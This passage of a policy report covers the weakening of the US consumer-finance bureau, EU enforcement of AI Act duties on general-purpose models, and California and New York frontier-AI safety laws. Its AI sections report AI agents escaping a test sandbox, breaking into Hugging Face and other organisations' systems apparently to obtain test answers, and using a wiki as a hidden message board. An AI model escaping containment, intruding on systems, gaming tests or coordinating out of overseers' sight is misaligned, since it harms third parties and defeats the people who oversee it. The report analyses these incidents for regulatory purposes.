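The bureau's funding also depends on the director wanting the money. Under the statute, the Fed must transfer whatever the director decides is "reasonably necessary" from its "combined earnings". In 2018 Mick Mulvaney, then acting director, requested nothing for one quarter and spent the bureau's reserves instead. In November 2025 the Justice Department advised that "combined earnings" meant profits after interest costs. The Fed was then paying more interest than it earned, so on this reading it had nothing to transfer, and Vought, the acting director, stopped requesting money.

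A federal judge in Washington rejected the theory on 30 December, days before the bureau would have run out of cash (Sweet (2025), in *No, the White House can’t defund the CFPB, judge says*). Judges in California and Oregon reached the same conclusion in March and September 2026. According to National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*, the Oregon judge noted that the department had deducted interest but no other expenses. She also held that the director has a duty to request the money the bureau needs. The administration had suspended the policy before the Oregon ruling (Hill (2026), in *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*).

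### Staff and cases

In April 2025 the administration sent layoff notices to more than 1,400 of the bureau's employees, which would have left about 200 (WBHM's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules*). The employees' union sued. That August a three-judge appeals panel ruled 2 to 1 for the administration, but the full court agreed to rehear the case. The administration then proposed a smaller cut that would leave 556 employees. In June 2026 the appeals court refused to let the new plan proceed immediately and sent it to a district judge for review (Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). The case was still pending when GAO reported in December.

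Many employees retired or left voluntarily without waiting for the outcome, which reduced the staff from 1,748 in January 2025 to 1,069 in July 2026. A court that stops an agency from firing its lawyers can't make them stay, and American courts rarely review a decision not to bring a case. Outsiders could sue over missed deadlines under the Clean Air Act, but the bureau's enforcement depends mostly on its leaders' judgement.

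According to GAO, the bureau closed 83 per cent of its ongoing examinations and dropped 57 per cent of its enforcement cases. The bureau itself reported that in the year to June 2026 it started one public action, ended 16 existing orders early and closed about 40 per cent of its investigations (National Law Review's *CFPB’s Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift*).

The bureau dropped a lawsuit that accused Capital One of misleading savers about its accounts and costing them more than $2 billion in interest. It also dropped one that accused three large banks and the operator of Zelle, a payment service, of doing too little about fraud. Popular Information's *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* counts 20 abandoned lawsuits. It also criticises the $1 penalty in the bureau's only new case, against Synapse, a company that couldn't account for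 at least $60 million of customers' deposits. But Synapse was bankrupt, and a token penalty could let its customers claim compensation from a fund of earlier fines.

The bureau says it now concentrates on identifiable victims with measurable losses, avoids repeating states' work and asks companies to fix problems voluntarily. These priorities are reasonable, and an elected administration may choose them, but they don't explain some of the bureau's decisions. The bureau had ordered Navy Federal, a credit union for military families, to refund $80.2 million in overdraft fees charged to members who had enough money in their accounts. Military families and improper fees are both on the bureau's list of priorities, but it cancelled the order in July 2025, and Navy Federal has paid none of the refunds.

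The Bureau's policy towards the states is also hard to reconcile with its actions. It promised to supervise less where states have "ample authority", but GAO found that it hasn't said which institutions this covers. It also stopped taking part in joint examinations with states, which makes the states' work harder.

Vought cited Bilt, a company whose cards people use to pay rent, as an example of voluntary enforcement. After Bilt had problems moving to a new partner bank, the bureau contacted the company, and more than 2,000 customers received a total of over $250,000. That was probably quicker than a lawsuit. But two weeks after Vought praised the result in Congress, other Bilt customers received mistaken debt-collection notices. Current and former officials told ProPublica that the bureau's earlier methods could have caught the underlying problem.

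### When complaining becomes too easy

The complaint database has a different problem, a surge in complaints. In 2025 the bureau sent companies about 5.4 million, more than twenty times as many as in 2018, according to *CFPB dodges GAO questions about data reliability, complaint database* (Bracken, 2026). Complaints about credit reports rose from 111,000 to 4.8 million. The bureau blames the increase on social media influencers, software that files complaints automatically, and credit-repair companies that charge people to complain while hiding their own involvement.

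GAO couldn't check this explanation because the bureau declined to answer its questions about the data. GAO found the figures reliable enough to describe trends, but an accurate count of complaints can still include many fakes. The bureau now requires people to dispute a credit report with the credit-reporting company first, and to verify an email address and phone number (Money Talks News' *Trump’s CFPB Closed 86% of Its Open Supervisory Actions*). These steps directly target fake complaints, though they may deter some honest ones.

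In August 2026 the bureau also stopped publishing what people wrote in their complaints, along with its charts of the data. It said the material was misleading and of little benefit. That decision is harder to justify, because the bureau could have removed duplicates or labelled doubtful entries instead. Outside researchers and lawyers can no longer read new complaints to look for patterns. The bureau had already removed more than a decade of guidance and public records from its website (Berry, 2026, *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports*).

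Even a well-run database misses harms that people can't see. A borrower knows her own interest rate but not what the bank offered a similar borrower of another race, so investigators often look for discrimination by comparing thousands of loans. The bureau now won't bring cases on statistics alone and wants direct evidence of intent and identified victims. It found no fair-lending violations in the year to June 2026, though it was still planning most of that year's examinations.

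### Was the bureau unaccountable?

Critics objected from the start to giving one official so much power. In 2009 Edward Yingling, president of the American Bankers Association, told Congress that the proposed agency "can do almost anything it wants to go beyond those laws". Critics later had a good example in the case of PHH, a mortgage company. An administrative judge had ordered PHH to pay about $6 million over referral payments, and in 2015 the bureau's first director, Richard Cordray, raised the amount to $109 million on his own authority. A federal appeals court threw out the order because Cordray had misread the law and applied his new reading to past conduct.

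The bureau's current leaders make the broader accusation that earlier administrations "weaponized" it and took it beyond its legal mandate, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Spent 2025 Reversing Fair Lending Efforts, Bureau Said in Annual Report*. In December 2026 the Fed's inspector general, who also audits the bureau, found that the monthly number of enforcement actions under Chopra was lower than or similar to the averages used for comparison. That weakens the claim that he brought unusually many cases, but it doesn't show whether each case was lawful.

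Defenders reply that the bureau always had checks on it. Courts could overturn its orders, as they did for PHH. A council of other regulators could veto its rules, and so could Congress, which in 2017 cancelled one that would have made it easier for customers to sue banks as a group. Like the bureau's director, the Comptroller of the Currency runs an agency alone and without annual appropriations. The defenders have the better argument about the period after 2020, when presidents could dismiss a director they thought was abusing the job. The objection applies more strongly to the original law, under which a director could have served a full term against the wishes of a newly elected president.

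### A change of party, or missing consumers?

The timing suggests that the bureau weakened because of a change of party rather than through the gradual decline Bernstein described. The bureau was still suing large banks in January 2025, and its new leaders halted most of its work the next month. But party alone doesn't explain the size of the cutback, because the bureau kept bringing cases during Trump's first term. His second administration was much more determined to close agencies, and the 2020 ruling let it replace the director immediately.

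Public enforcement by federal banking regulators seems to have declined more slowly. It has fallen steadily for a decade under both parties, according to Campbell (2026), in *Study shows decade-long decline in federal enforcement activity*. A change of president can't explain that trend, though some of it may reflect better behavior by banks.

The bureau was probably easier to attack because consumers weren't organised. Millions of people had used it, but someone who gets a credit report corrected has little reason to join a campaign years later. Although the bureau could do technical work that consumers couldn't do themselves, it had no votes or donations to supply when its own leaders turned against it.

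The bureau's defenders were mainly groups with more at stake than individual consumers. The staff union, which was protecting its members' jobs, delayed the layoffs and won the first funding ruling. More than twenty states brought the Oregon case, partly because their investigators rely on consumer complaints and data from the bureau. After the bureau dropped its lawsuits against Capital One and Zelle's operator, New York's attorney general sued both over much the same conduct. Nonprofit groups brought the California funding case.

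Private lawyers are also taking an interest in claims the bureau has stopped pursuing. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026), from a law firm that advises financial companies, mentions a District of Columbia Bar course on such claims. Private lawsuits can replace only part of the bureau's work, because consumers cannot sue under the main federal ban on unfair, deceptive and abusive financial practices, and many have signed contracts that send disputes to private arbitration.

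The bureau also still has its most important political entrepreneur, Elizabeth Warren, who defends it as a senator. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Asharq Al-Awsat expects her to chair the Senate Banking Committee. As chair, she could hold hearings and obstruct Johnson's confirmation, but she couldn't make an acting director open an investigation. Ballard Spahr thinks the bureau could regain its former strength in January 2029, when the next president takes office.

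## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on companies that develop *general-purpose AI models*, which can do many kinds of tasks and are built into many products. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission couldn't investigate or fine a company for breaking them until 2 August 2026.

By early December 2026 the Commission had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies and had fined none. Four months is too short to judge whether enforcement is weak. But the Commission's powers, the size of its enforcement staff and who can complain to it are already known, and all three mattered in the earlier cases.

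### The duties and who has them

The rules apply to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 of the act requires these companies to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Companies whose models are free and openly licensed are mostly exempt from the first two duties.

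Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which the act describes as having "systemic risk". The risks include loss of human control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

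The copyright duties benefit publishers and record companies, which have lawyers and trade associations, so their politics is close to what Wilson called interest group politics. Article 55 better fits his category of entrepreneurial politics, because it protects hundreds of millions of people from events that may never happen and puts the burden on a small number of firms. An ordinary user can't tell whether a company tested its model properly, just as a pedestrian couldn't tell how much nitrogen oxide a car emitted.

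### The code of practice

Article 55 doesn't specify how thorough a risk assessment must be, or what counts as an "undue" delay. Independent experts worked out many of these details in a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, about ten weeks after the act's deadline for it. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter promise to write a framework for managing the risks, to have outsiders evaluate their models in most cases, and to report incidents by fixed deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

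Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in another way that it meets its legal duties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta didn't sign any of it.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

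Another part of the act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems. The amending law of July 2026 delayed most of them from August 2026 to December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

The Commission wanted the new dates to depend partly on its decision that technical standards were ready. Parliament and the national governments insisted on fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Fixed dates make delay easier to spot, as they did with the American rules on toxic pollution.

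The amendments didn't delay the duties on model providers or the Commission's power to enforce them. They also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some finished AI systems, including those inside the largest online platforms. The office can now inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of a company's average daily turnover, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

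The many companies covered by the high-risk rules won relief before the few model providers, so a small group of regulated firms doesn't always do best after a law passes. The reason may be that the high-risk rules would have burdened businesses throughout Europe, whereas most of the leading model providers are American. The local businesses had an advantage much like that of the small American banks that won relief in 2018. The missing standards were also a legitimate reason for some delay, and the model duties were harder to postpone because they already applied.

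### From a question to a fine

| Step | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and answers by a set date |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model or appoint outside experts to do so |
| Corrective measure (Article 93) | Order the provider to comply or reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | Charge up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

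A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore owe up to €900 million. For a company with €100 million, 3 per cent would be only €3 million, so the maximum would be €15 million.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out how evaluations and fines work. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and as much access as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, a sensible precaution after Volkswagen's defeat device. The Commission chooses any outside experts itself and has to consider whether they have worked for the provider in the previous year, whereas car manufacturers usually chose their own testing body.

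Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the violation to impose the fine, and most formal steps restart this period, up to a usual maximum of ten years. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of a violation and a risk of serious damage.

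On paper, these powers are far stronger than those European officials had over diesel cars before 2017. The Commission is the only enforcer for the whole EU, so a provider can't look for a more lenient national authority. But the Commission has no deadline for using any of these powers, and nothing like the Clean Air Act's "hammer" takes effect if it does nothing.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq says 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents model providers in their dealings with the AI Office. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September but did not clarify when it had sent them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus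 primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, covered security, testing by outside experts and how the companies monitor their models after release. The other set went to companies that hadn't published a summary of their training content and hadn't taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These requests were for the missing summaries and an account of how the companies follow EU copyright law. Mondaq counts more than 30 companies in the second group, whereas KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) gives that figure for all recipients.

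The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could easily mislead a company. The AI Office can make two kinds of request about the finished AI systems it supervises. A company may ignore a simple request, but if it answers, it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. A request made by formal decision is stricter, and the company can also be fined for an incomplete answer.

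This distinction doesn't appear in the rules for models. The current text of Article 91 provides only that the company "shall supply the information requested" (European Commission, *Article 91*). Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with such a request (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*). A model provider therefore probably has to answer even a "simple" request, though no court has ruled on this.

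### Questions about escaped agents

The new powers took effect soon after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, which can act on computers by themselves, had broken into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face during a test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. Both companies had told the Commission before they told the public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026).

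Later disclosures were less orderly. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission said it had received an incident report, but its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, wouldn't say when. KIberblick cites a report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the episode for weeks. If that is true, and if the episode was serious enough to require a report, outsiders need to know when the Commission received it to judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as required.

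On 11 September Regnier told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could recall a model in an extreme case. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies had filed reports but her officials lacked an overall picture. She said officials had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies themselves didn't always know what their agents were doing (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

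The Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing their replies.

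Any case would be legally difficult because the act generally exempts research and testing that a company does before putting a model on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules wouldn't apply during testing but would once a model got out of the test and affected the EU market. On that reading, the law would cover a model in testing only after the company had failed to contain it.

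Article 55 gives the Commission a stronger argument. It requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may come from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggested a similar approach, treating the incidents as a failure of risk assessment. But the companies can reply that a general exemption for testing means little if it disappears whenever a test goes wrong. As with the ban on defeat devices in cars, the wording leaves room for years of litigation, and the Commission would be wise to publish its interpretation before the next incident.

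### Who can raise the alarm

Members of the public can't use the AI Office's complaint tool to report that a model provider has broken its duties. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes violations of Articles 53 to 55. The tool is based on Article 85, which lets anyone complain to the authorities that supervise finished AI systems. A person could use it to report a suspect chatbot on a large platform, but not to report that the company had skipped the risk assessment for the model behind it. Anyone can still write to the Commission or a newspaper, but they won't have the status of a formal complainant.

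Three other groups can report a model provider. One is *downstream providers*, companies that build their products on someone else's model. Under Article 89, a downstream provider can file a complaint about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, and it has a right to be heard before the Commission closes a case that its complaint started. But it has to give its name, and the model provider may get access to the file if the Commission brings a case. A start-up whose only product runs on one company's model would need a very good reason to accuse that company. It is also more likely to complain about missing documentation, which costs it money, than about the risk that the model could help someone make a weapon.

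In November 2025, the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool that lets people with a professional connection to a provider, such as employees and contractors, report anonymously. They are the most likely to know about a skipped test, but those at a small company may doubt that anonymity would protect them if only a few people knew about the problem.

A panel of 60 independent scientists can also act for the public. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Under Article 91, it can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs. Punto Informatico reports that the AI Office followed the panel's advice when it sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn. The panel is a better substitute for public complaints than anything European drivers had before 2015, but it still depends on others to find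 out what happened inside a company.

These channels make fire-alarm oversight possible, but the only one open to the affected public does not cover the relevant duties. This gap probably matters less for Article 55 than it seems to, since few citizens would have evidence of a violation. Research groups and campaigners are more likely to have evidence, but they would have no formal right to make the Commission consider it, even if they had measured a dangerous capability in a released model as the ICCT's researchers measured Volkswagen's exhaust.

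### Dialogue first, and how long it should last

The Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that technical discussions with providers are its "first tool of choice" and that it will use its formal powers where discussions aren't enough. Its officials held such discussions throughout the first year and used them to learn how companies assess risks.

There is a good case for regulating through informal contact. Nobody has regulated these models for long, and the companies know much more about them than officials do. A company that expects a fine may let its lawyers answer every question, while the early warnings from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that informal contact can produce information quickly. The first round of copyright requests also gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the requests went to those that had stayed out of the talks.

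But regular dialogue could make officials too friendly with the companies, as Bernstein warned. Like the unions in the Guatemala case, outsiders have no way to end failing talks. The companies' replies are also confidential, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the talks are working.

In a letter sent before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence enforcement for years. She wanted the AI Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not to neglect biological risks and loss of control because they had not yet caused a visible accident. The Commission partly met the letter's demand by sending requests within weeks of 2 August.

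The size of the AI Office is a more serious limit. In July 2026 it had 145 employees, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to those two teams, the teams would have only 110 people. A report by the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Outside experts can do some evaluations, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing advanced models from OpenAI and Anthropic in September. But the office still needs enough specialists of its own to judge a company's 200-page risk assessment.

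The United States government puts a kind of pressure on the EU that none of the American regulators faced. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". Bloomberg expects formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase the tension. There is no public evidence that American pressure has delayed any case under the AI Act. But European trade officials could offer to enforce the rules less strictly against a model provider in exchange for lower tariffs, and the Europeans whom Article 55 protects might never learn of it.

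## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no federal safety law for the most advanced AI models, but three states have passed their own. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Each law requires developers to publish safety plans and report certain serious incidents to the state.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal OpenAI test. The law probably didn't require OpenAI to tell the state, partly because legislators had narrowed the definition of an incident before passing the bill. The developers therefore made their most important gains before the bill became law.

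### What the laws require

SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This compute threshold is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
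|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers, with the same revenue threshold |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents | Much the same |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
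| Compulsory outside audits | No | No |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Private right of action | Only for employees who suffer retaliation | No |
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois based its law on the same three elements of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that Illinois was also the first state to require outside safety auditors.

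California's central requirement is that large developers write a framework and follow it. Under the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, reduces that risk and responds to incidents. It must also describe the developer's approach to outside assessment, but the developer doesn't have to commission any.

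SB 53 also lets a developer lower its own standards if it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development in some circumstances. The law makes such changes visible but doesn't prevent them, and a company that promises less has fewer commitments it could violate.

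The penalties in SB 53 are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the EU can fine a company 3 per cent. Frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue must also report incidents, but SB 53 provides no fine if they fail to, because its penalty section covers only large developers.

There is a reasonable case for starting with a modest law. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure leaves companies room to experiment and lets legislators respond to demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. The EPA's experience with toxic pollutants supports part of this argument, since the agency set only seven limits in twenty years under a very strict duty. But the argument depends on the state learning about the risks.

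### What disappeared before the laws passed

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stronger than SB 53. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to avoid catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. The attorney general could have sued over harm that a violation caused. The maximum penalty would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 per cent for later ones. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum for a first violation would have been $10 million, ten times the limit in SB 53.

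OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported it. Eight of the state's members of Congress also intervened, which is unusual for a state bill, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security".

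Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put those ideas into SB 53. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls the new bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored SB 53, and Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, according to McKay's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*.

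The legislature also weakened SB 53 before passing it. In July 2025 the bill still required annual outside audits from 2030, and a California Assembly committee set the revenue threshold for a large developer at $100 million. By September, legislators had removed the audit requirement and raised the threshold to $500 million. Another late amendment limited certain kinds of critical safety incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to the California Assembly analysis. Legislators also removed the attorney general's power to write detailed rules, which made it harder for officials to fill gaps in the law later.

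Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the changes to lobbying by the technology industry. Lobbying is a plausible cause, but Newsom's veto had already shown Wiener what kind of bill wouldn't become law. Newsom said SB 53 "does a little, not enough", as quoted in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025).

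Much the same happened in New York. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed penalties of $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that cut the penalties by 90% and brought the bill close to California's law. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the version she signed while also calling for a federal law.

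In both states the companies had to persuade only one official, the governor, who could use the veto to bargain over every clause before the public had a law to defend. This is compatible with You's finding that much lobbying comes after the vote, but here bargaining before the vote removed provisions that the firms would otherwise have had to fight during implementation.

### Which employees can speak up

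Without audits, the state depends heavily on people inside the companies to report problems. SB 53 bans retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If a whistleblower shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also recover her lawyers' fees.

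It isn't clear how many people the protection covers. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", which a court could read to mean only the safety team. Under that reading, an engineer who notices during a training run that someone has switched off the monitoring might not qualify, although she may know more about the danger than anyone on that team. A court could also read "addressing risk" more broadly and include her. The definition doesn't mention contractors, whom SB 1047 would have covered.

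California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves intact, narrows this gap by protecting other employees who report a violation of SB 53. The engineer would therefore be protected if she reported what she reasonably believed was a breach of the company's own framework. She would have less protection if she reported something dangerous that broke no rule, which is quite likely because SB 53 lets each company write its own rules.

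### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off some of their usual safeguards and confined them to what it believed was an isolated environment. The models got out, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

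SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), New York and Illinois use the same definition. Assuming at least one of OpenAI's models passed the 10²⁶ threshold, the definition applies as follows.

| Kind of incident | Does the break-in fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No. The agents broke into another company's systems, and there were no injuries |
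| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No. The harm was far below the threshold |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control, but there were no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Arguably |

A *catastrophic risk* in SB 53 is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The model must also do one of several things, such as carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evade its developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

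The fourth category is difficult because all of its conditions must be met. The agents certainly got around OpenAI's controls. Whether they used "deceptive techniques" depends on whether they hid what they were doing or simply took every available route. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought public information couldn't settle this.

The law's exception for tests covers only evaluations designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking inside a closed environment, so the exception probably doesn't apply. KQED reports that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the law's wording is narrower than that.

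Arnold and Llerena considered the last condition the hardest to meet, because an incident with little financial damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe. But the statute's test is whether the incident showed an increased risk, not whether it caused great harm. OpenAI later called the attack a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now "collaborate through unapproved channels" and take dangerous actions that nobody had directed, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A lawyer for the state could quote that as evidence of both concealment and increased risk.

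On balance, OpenAI's duty to report the incident was doubtful in July and somewhat more plausible by the end of August. Pho reports that California judged the incident not to meet the threshold. If the duty had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, so by 5 August at the latest.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. It is not publicly known whether this included a report under SB 53. Even a compulsory report could have been very short, because the law requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a brief description, and whether it involved internal use of the model.

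The larger problem is that a company does not have to report an event until it decides that the event involved deception and increased catastrophic risk, yet officials would often need the report to judge either question. Arnold and Llerena would instead require companies to report unexpected behaviour that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Companies would send in more trivial reports, but a short report takes little effort.

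This was mainly a badly designed law rather than an implementation failure, by the definitions used for the earlier cases. Legislators had removed the duty from the bill, so the state can't be blamed for not applying it.

### A year of confidential reports

Developers and members of the public can report incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through an online portal, described in the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Large developers also use the portal to send summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries are due every three months, unless a company chooses "another reasonable schedule" and tells the office.

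The portal's page doesn't give the number of reports received, or the staff and budget available to read them. Incident reports, risk summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from California's public records law. The office's first annual account of the incidents, due from January 2027, will combine the figures and leave out the companies' names.

Confidentiality is useful because a report might describe a weakness that other attackers could use, and a company may be franker if its rivals can't read what it writes. But it also makes the office's work nearly impossible to judge from outside. If the first account mentions three incidents, there may have been only three, companies may have decided that thirty others didn't qualify, or the office may never have questioned the companies. The state could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many reports it rejected, how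 often it asked for more information and how many people did the work.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that SB 53 has no systematic way of checking whether companies comply, so the state has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the law more hopefully, as an exchange in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies verify the results. The evidence this produces can then guide stricter laws.

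The first half of that exchange is much better developed than the second. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports but doesn't let it inspect models or demand internal documents. Ziosi and colleagues themselves say California needs stronger ways of evaluating models and more information about serious incidents. They also think early choices, such as how much detail a framework must contain, will affect the state's work for years.

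In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour such as deception. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and the group said the company's framework required the safeguards for such models. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if a model could also work by itself for long periods. It accepted that the wording was ambiguous but said it had complied with the law.

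Only the attorney general can take such a dispute to court, and the Midas Project had no right to a decision. The company that stood to gain from the ambiguity had written the text. With the Volcker Rule, regulators at least wrote the definition of market-making, though banks heavily influenced it.

Few people have expertise in this field, and they move quickly between the institutions that need them. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group now works at the Office of Emergency Services. Another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. A state office will find it hard to keep specialists whom the companies it oversees also want to hire, though none of these moves shows improper influence.

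### The attorney general uses an older law

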